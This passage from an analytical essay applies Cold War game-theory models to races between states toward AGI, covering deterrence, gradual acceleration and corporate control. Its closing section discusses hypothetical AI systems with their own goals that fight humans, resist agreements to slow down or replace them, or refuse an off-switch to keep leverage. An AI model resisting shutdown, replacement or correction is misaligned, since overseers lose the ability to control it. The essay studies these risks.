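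In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon makes a similar point about weapons. An AGI might design an excellent drone swarm, but a country would still have to build factories, train its forces and settle thousands of small disputes about how to use the drones. He suspects that the greatest military advantage may go to whichever country is best at reorganising its defence industry, an ability that depends at least as much on its government as on its AI.

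One can add this uncertainty to the RAND model as a probability that being first actually brings the advantage people expect. With a shared cost of 25, the critical risk changes as follows:

| Chance that AGI becomes an advantage | Gain from accelerating | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.68 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.84 |

A government that takes the CNAS argument seriously should therefore be much slower to join a race. But the new term in the formula is a guess, and it can outweigh all the others. Nuclear planners had to guess how much their enemies valued survival, but not whether a bomb would be useful.

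### Fearon's case that retaliation survives

Fearon disagrees with people who expect the winner of a race to AGI to escape nuclear deterrence. He thinks nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AGI could make a rival far richer and its army far better without changing this.

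AGI could undo nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A successful strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores, and destroy them all at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack.

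Rehearsal matters because small differences in the reliability of each step can greatly change an attack's chance of success. Suppose an attack has 1,000 steps that must all work, and failures are independent. If each step works 99.9 percent of the time, the attack succeeds 37 percent of the time. If each works 99.99 percent of the time, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. A leader deciding whether to attack would need to know which reliability figure was right, and without rehearsal even a superintelligence would have little evidence.

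The defender could also make an attack harder by using decoys, hiding weapons on the seabed or in orbit, or keeping its submarines in a large lake, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. A cyberattack might disable the defender's command system for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the system recovered. The defender could respond by cutting the system off from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes.

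Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country can deliver a bomb without a missile. Smugglers can bring large quantities of drugs across a border, so an enemy could probably bring in a small nuclear device. Fearon admits he would have no answer if AGI could brainwash the people who control the weapons, but adds that nuclear war might not be "even a top-five problem" in that case.

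Rendall and colleagues list ways superintelligence might still bring the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects, including finding submarines and mobile launchers, building a leakproof missile defence and inventing biological weapons. The best reply to Fearon is that technology may advance too fast for a country to protect its weapons in time. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, if nobody agrees to slow down, a decade may well bring a century's worth of technological progress. A country that needed five years to protect its weapons could then face an attacker with fifty years' worth of new technology.

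The attacker would also have to build its new weapons, though, while the defender could start using decoys and moving its submarines straight away. Fearon's argument is therefore fairly strong for a sudden physical attack. It is weaker for slower methods, such as corrupting the officers in charge, and it applies only to countries that keep their weapons well hidden.

If Fearon is right, much of the motive for preventive war disappears, because a country that loses the race can still protect its vital interests. A government doesn't have to be certain of this to wait. The state in the earlier example attacked only if it thought it was more than 30 percent likely to lose its independence, so it would wait if it was at least 70 percent confident that its nuclear weapons would still protect it.

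Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but he worries that AI could make both sides more afraid of being attacked in a severe crisis. This mutual fear is the problem Schelling originally described, so the Cold War measures still apply to two nuclear-armed states whose forces AI has made somewhat more vulnerable.

Cold War measures of crisis stability apply less well to the race itself. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but they can't restore a market that a rival has captured or stop an AI that nobody controls. Since a company that loses can't strike back, Kent and Thaler's index has no second strike to compare with the first. Ellsberg's formula avoids this problem because it uses only how bad each outcome would be, whatever causes it.

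### Small steps, many players and changing values

A nuclear attack begins at a definite moment, but CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor one that outsiders could observe. If so, the phrase "the rival acts first" loses much of its meaning.

Dividing a decision into small steps can also change the game. In the RAND model with a shared cost of 25, suppose a country can accelerate in ten equal steps. Each step brings a tenth of the gain, or 1.6. The early steps are fairly safe and the later ones increasingly dangerous, but the ten costs still add up to 25.

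| Step | Shared cost | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 3 | 1.25 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 4.75 | 0.66 |

If the countries had to choose between full acceleration and none, the critical risk would be 0.36. When they can move gradually, both take the first three steps no matter how much they trust each other. They don't have a real chance of stopping until later, when the danger is greater and they have less time to negotiate.

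Governments and companies can try to create the definite moments that the technology lacks. Pachocki proposes common limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Kaplan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Others could then watch for a company crossing the limit. But a limit on pretraining could encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss does not measure. Kent's group found a similar weakness in treaties that limited the number of weapons regardless of type.

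The chance that a rival acts also grows with the length of the race. If the rival has a 1 percent chance of acting in any week, the chance that it acts is 2 percent over a two-week crisis and 41 percent over a year, which exceeds a critical risk of 0.36. A government that uses a single probability for a long race has to decide what period that probability covers.

The Cold War models also assume two governments that control their own weapons. Kreps warns that a crisis over AI could begin with a company's misstep rather than a government's decision. In the same collection, Miles Brundage notes that leading companies now typically describe external testing lasting days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better procedures and partly to competition.

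Schelling's fixed probability of an unintended attack can represent a government's incomplete control over its AI companies. Suppose the American government wants to hold back, but each of four companies has an independent 15 percent chance of accelerating anyway. The chance that at least one does is 48 percent. If China's critical risk was 36 percent, it would then accelerate even if it fully trusted Washington's intentions. Better control over the companies would help more here than another promise between presidents.

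Divided control can also make a rival seem less threatening. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could effectively use an AGI that belonged to a private company. If so, they would expect to lose less by coming second.

The models also hold each side's values fixed while it decides. That is reasonable for a crisis that lasts days, but a race can outlast the governments that began it. Hatz describes research by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb made radical ideas respectable. Influential Americans seriously considered giving up the country's nuclear monopoly to an international organisation. The mood did not last, partly because relations with the Soviet Union were worsening, and the plan failed.

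An analyst can recalculate the critical risk whenever values change. In the deployment example, it falls from 0.80 to 0.20 as the value of AGI rises from 40 to 100. But governments may anticipate such changes. If each expects the other to find AGI irresistible in three years, their restraint may end sooner.

### When the weapon can choose

A missile has no goals of its own. The models of AI races assume the same of AI, treating a catastrophe as an accident with a certain probability. Goldstein instead considers AI systems that have their own goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are powerful enough to fight them.

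Goldstein's analysis includes a coordination game in which humans and AI systems are already at war and each side chooses between limited and total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If they choose differently, the side that chooses total war gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. These payoffs give a critical risk of 0.5, so the formula itself can be applied to a game in which one player is an AI.

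Estimating the corresponding probability is much harder. Schelling argued that enemies limit their wars by recognising the same obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no territory, cities or civilians, so there may be no boundary that both sides have a reason to respect. American analysts may have misjudged Soviet leaders, but they could assume that those leaders wanted to stay alive and keep their cities.

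An AI that reacts to human decisions could also make restraint dangerous. In the RAND model with a shared loss of 25, each country gets 60 if both are cautious and 51 if it accelerates alone. Suppose an existing AI would resist an agreement to slow down or replace it, creating a 5 percent chance that each country loses 200. Mutual caution is then worth 50 to each country, less than the 51 from accelerating alone, so both accelerate even if they trust each other completely.

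Mueller thinks AI is unlikely, at least in the near term, to take control of military forces on a large scale and start wars by itself, and that people can prevent this. While that remains true, it is reasonable to represent an AI's decisions as a fixed probability of disaster, but not once that probability depends on what the AI expects people to do. Goldstein gives the example of an off-switch, which people would want for safety. An AI that agreed to one would give up the power it needed to hold people to the rest of the bargain.
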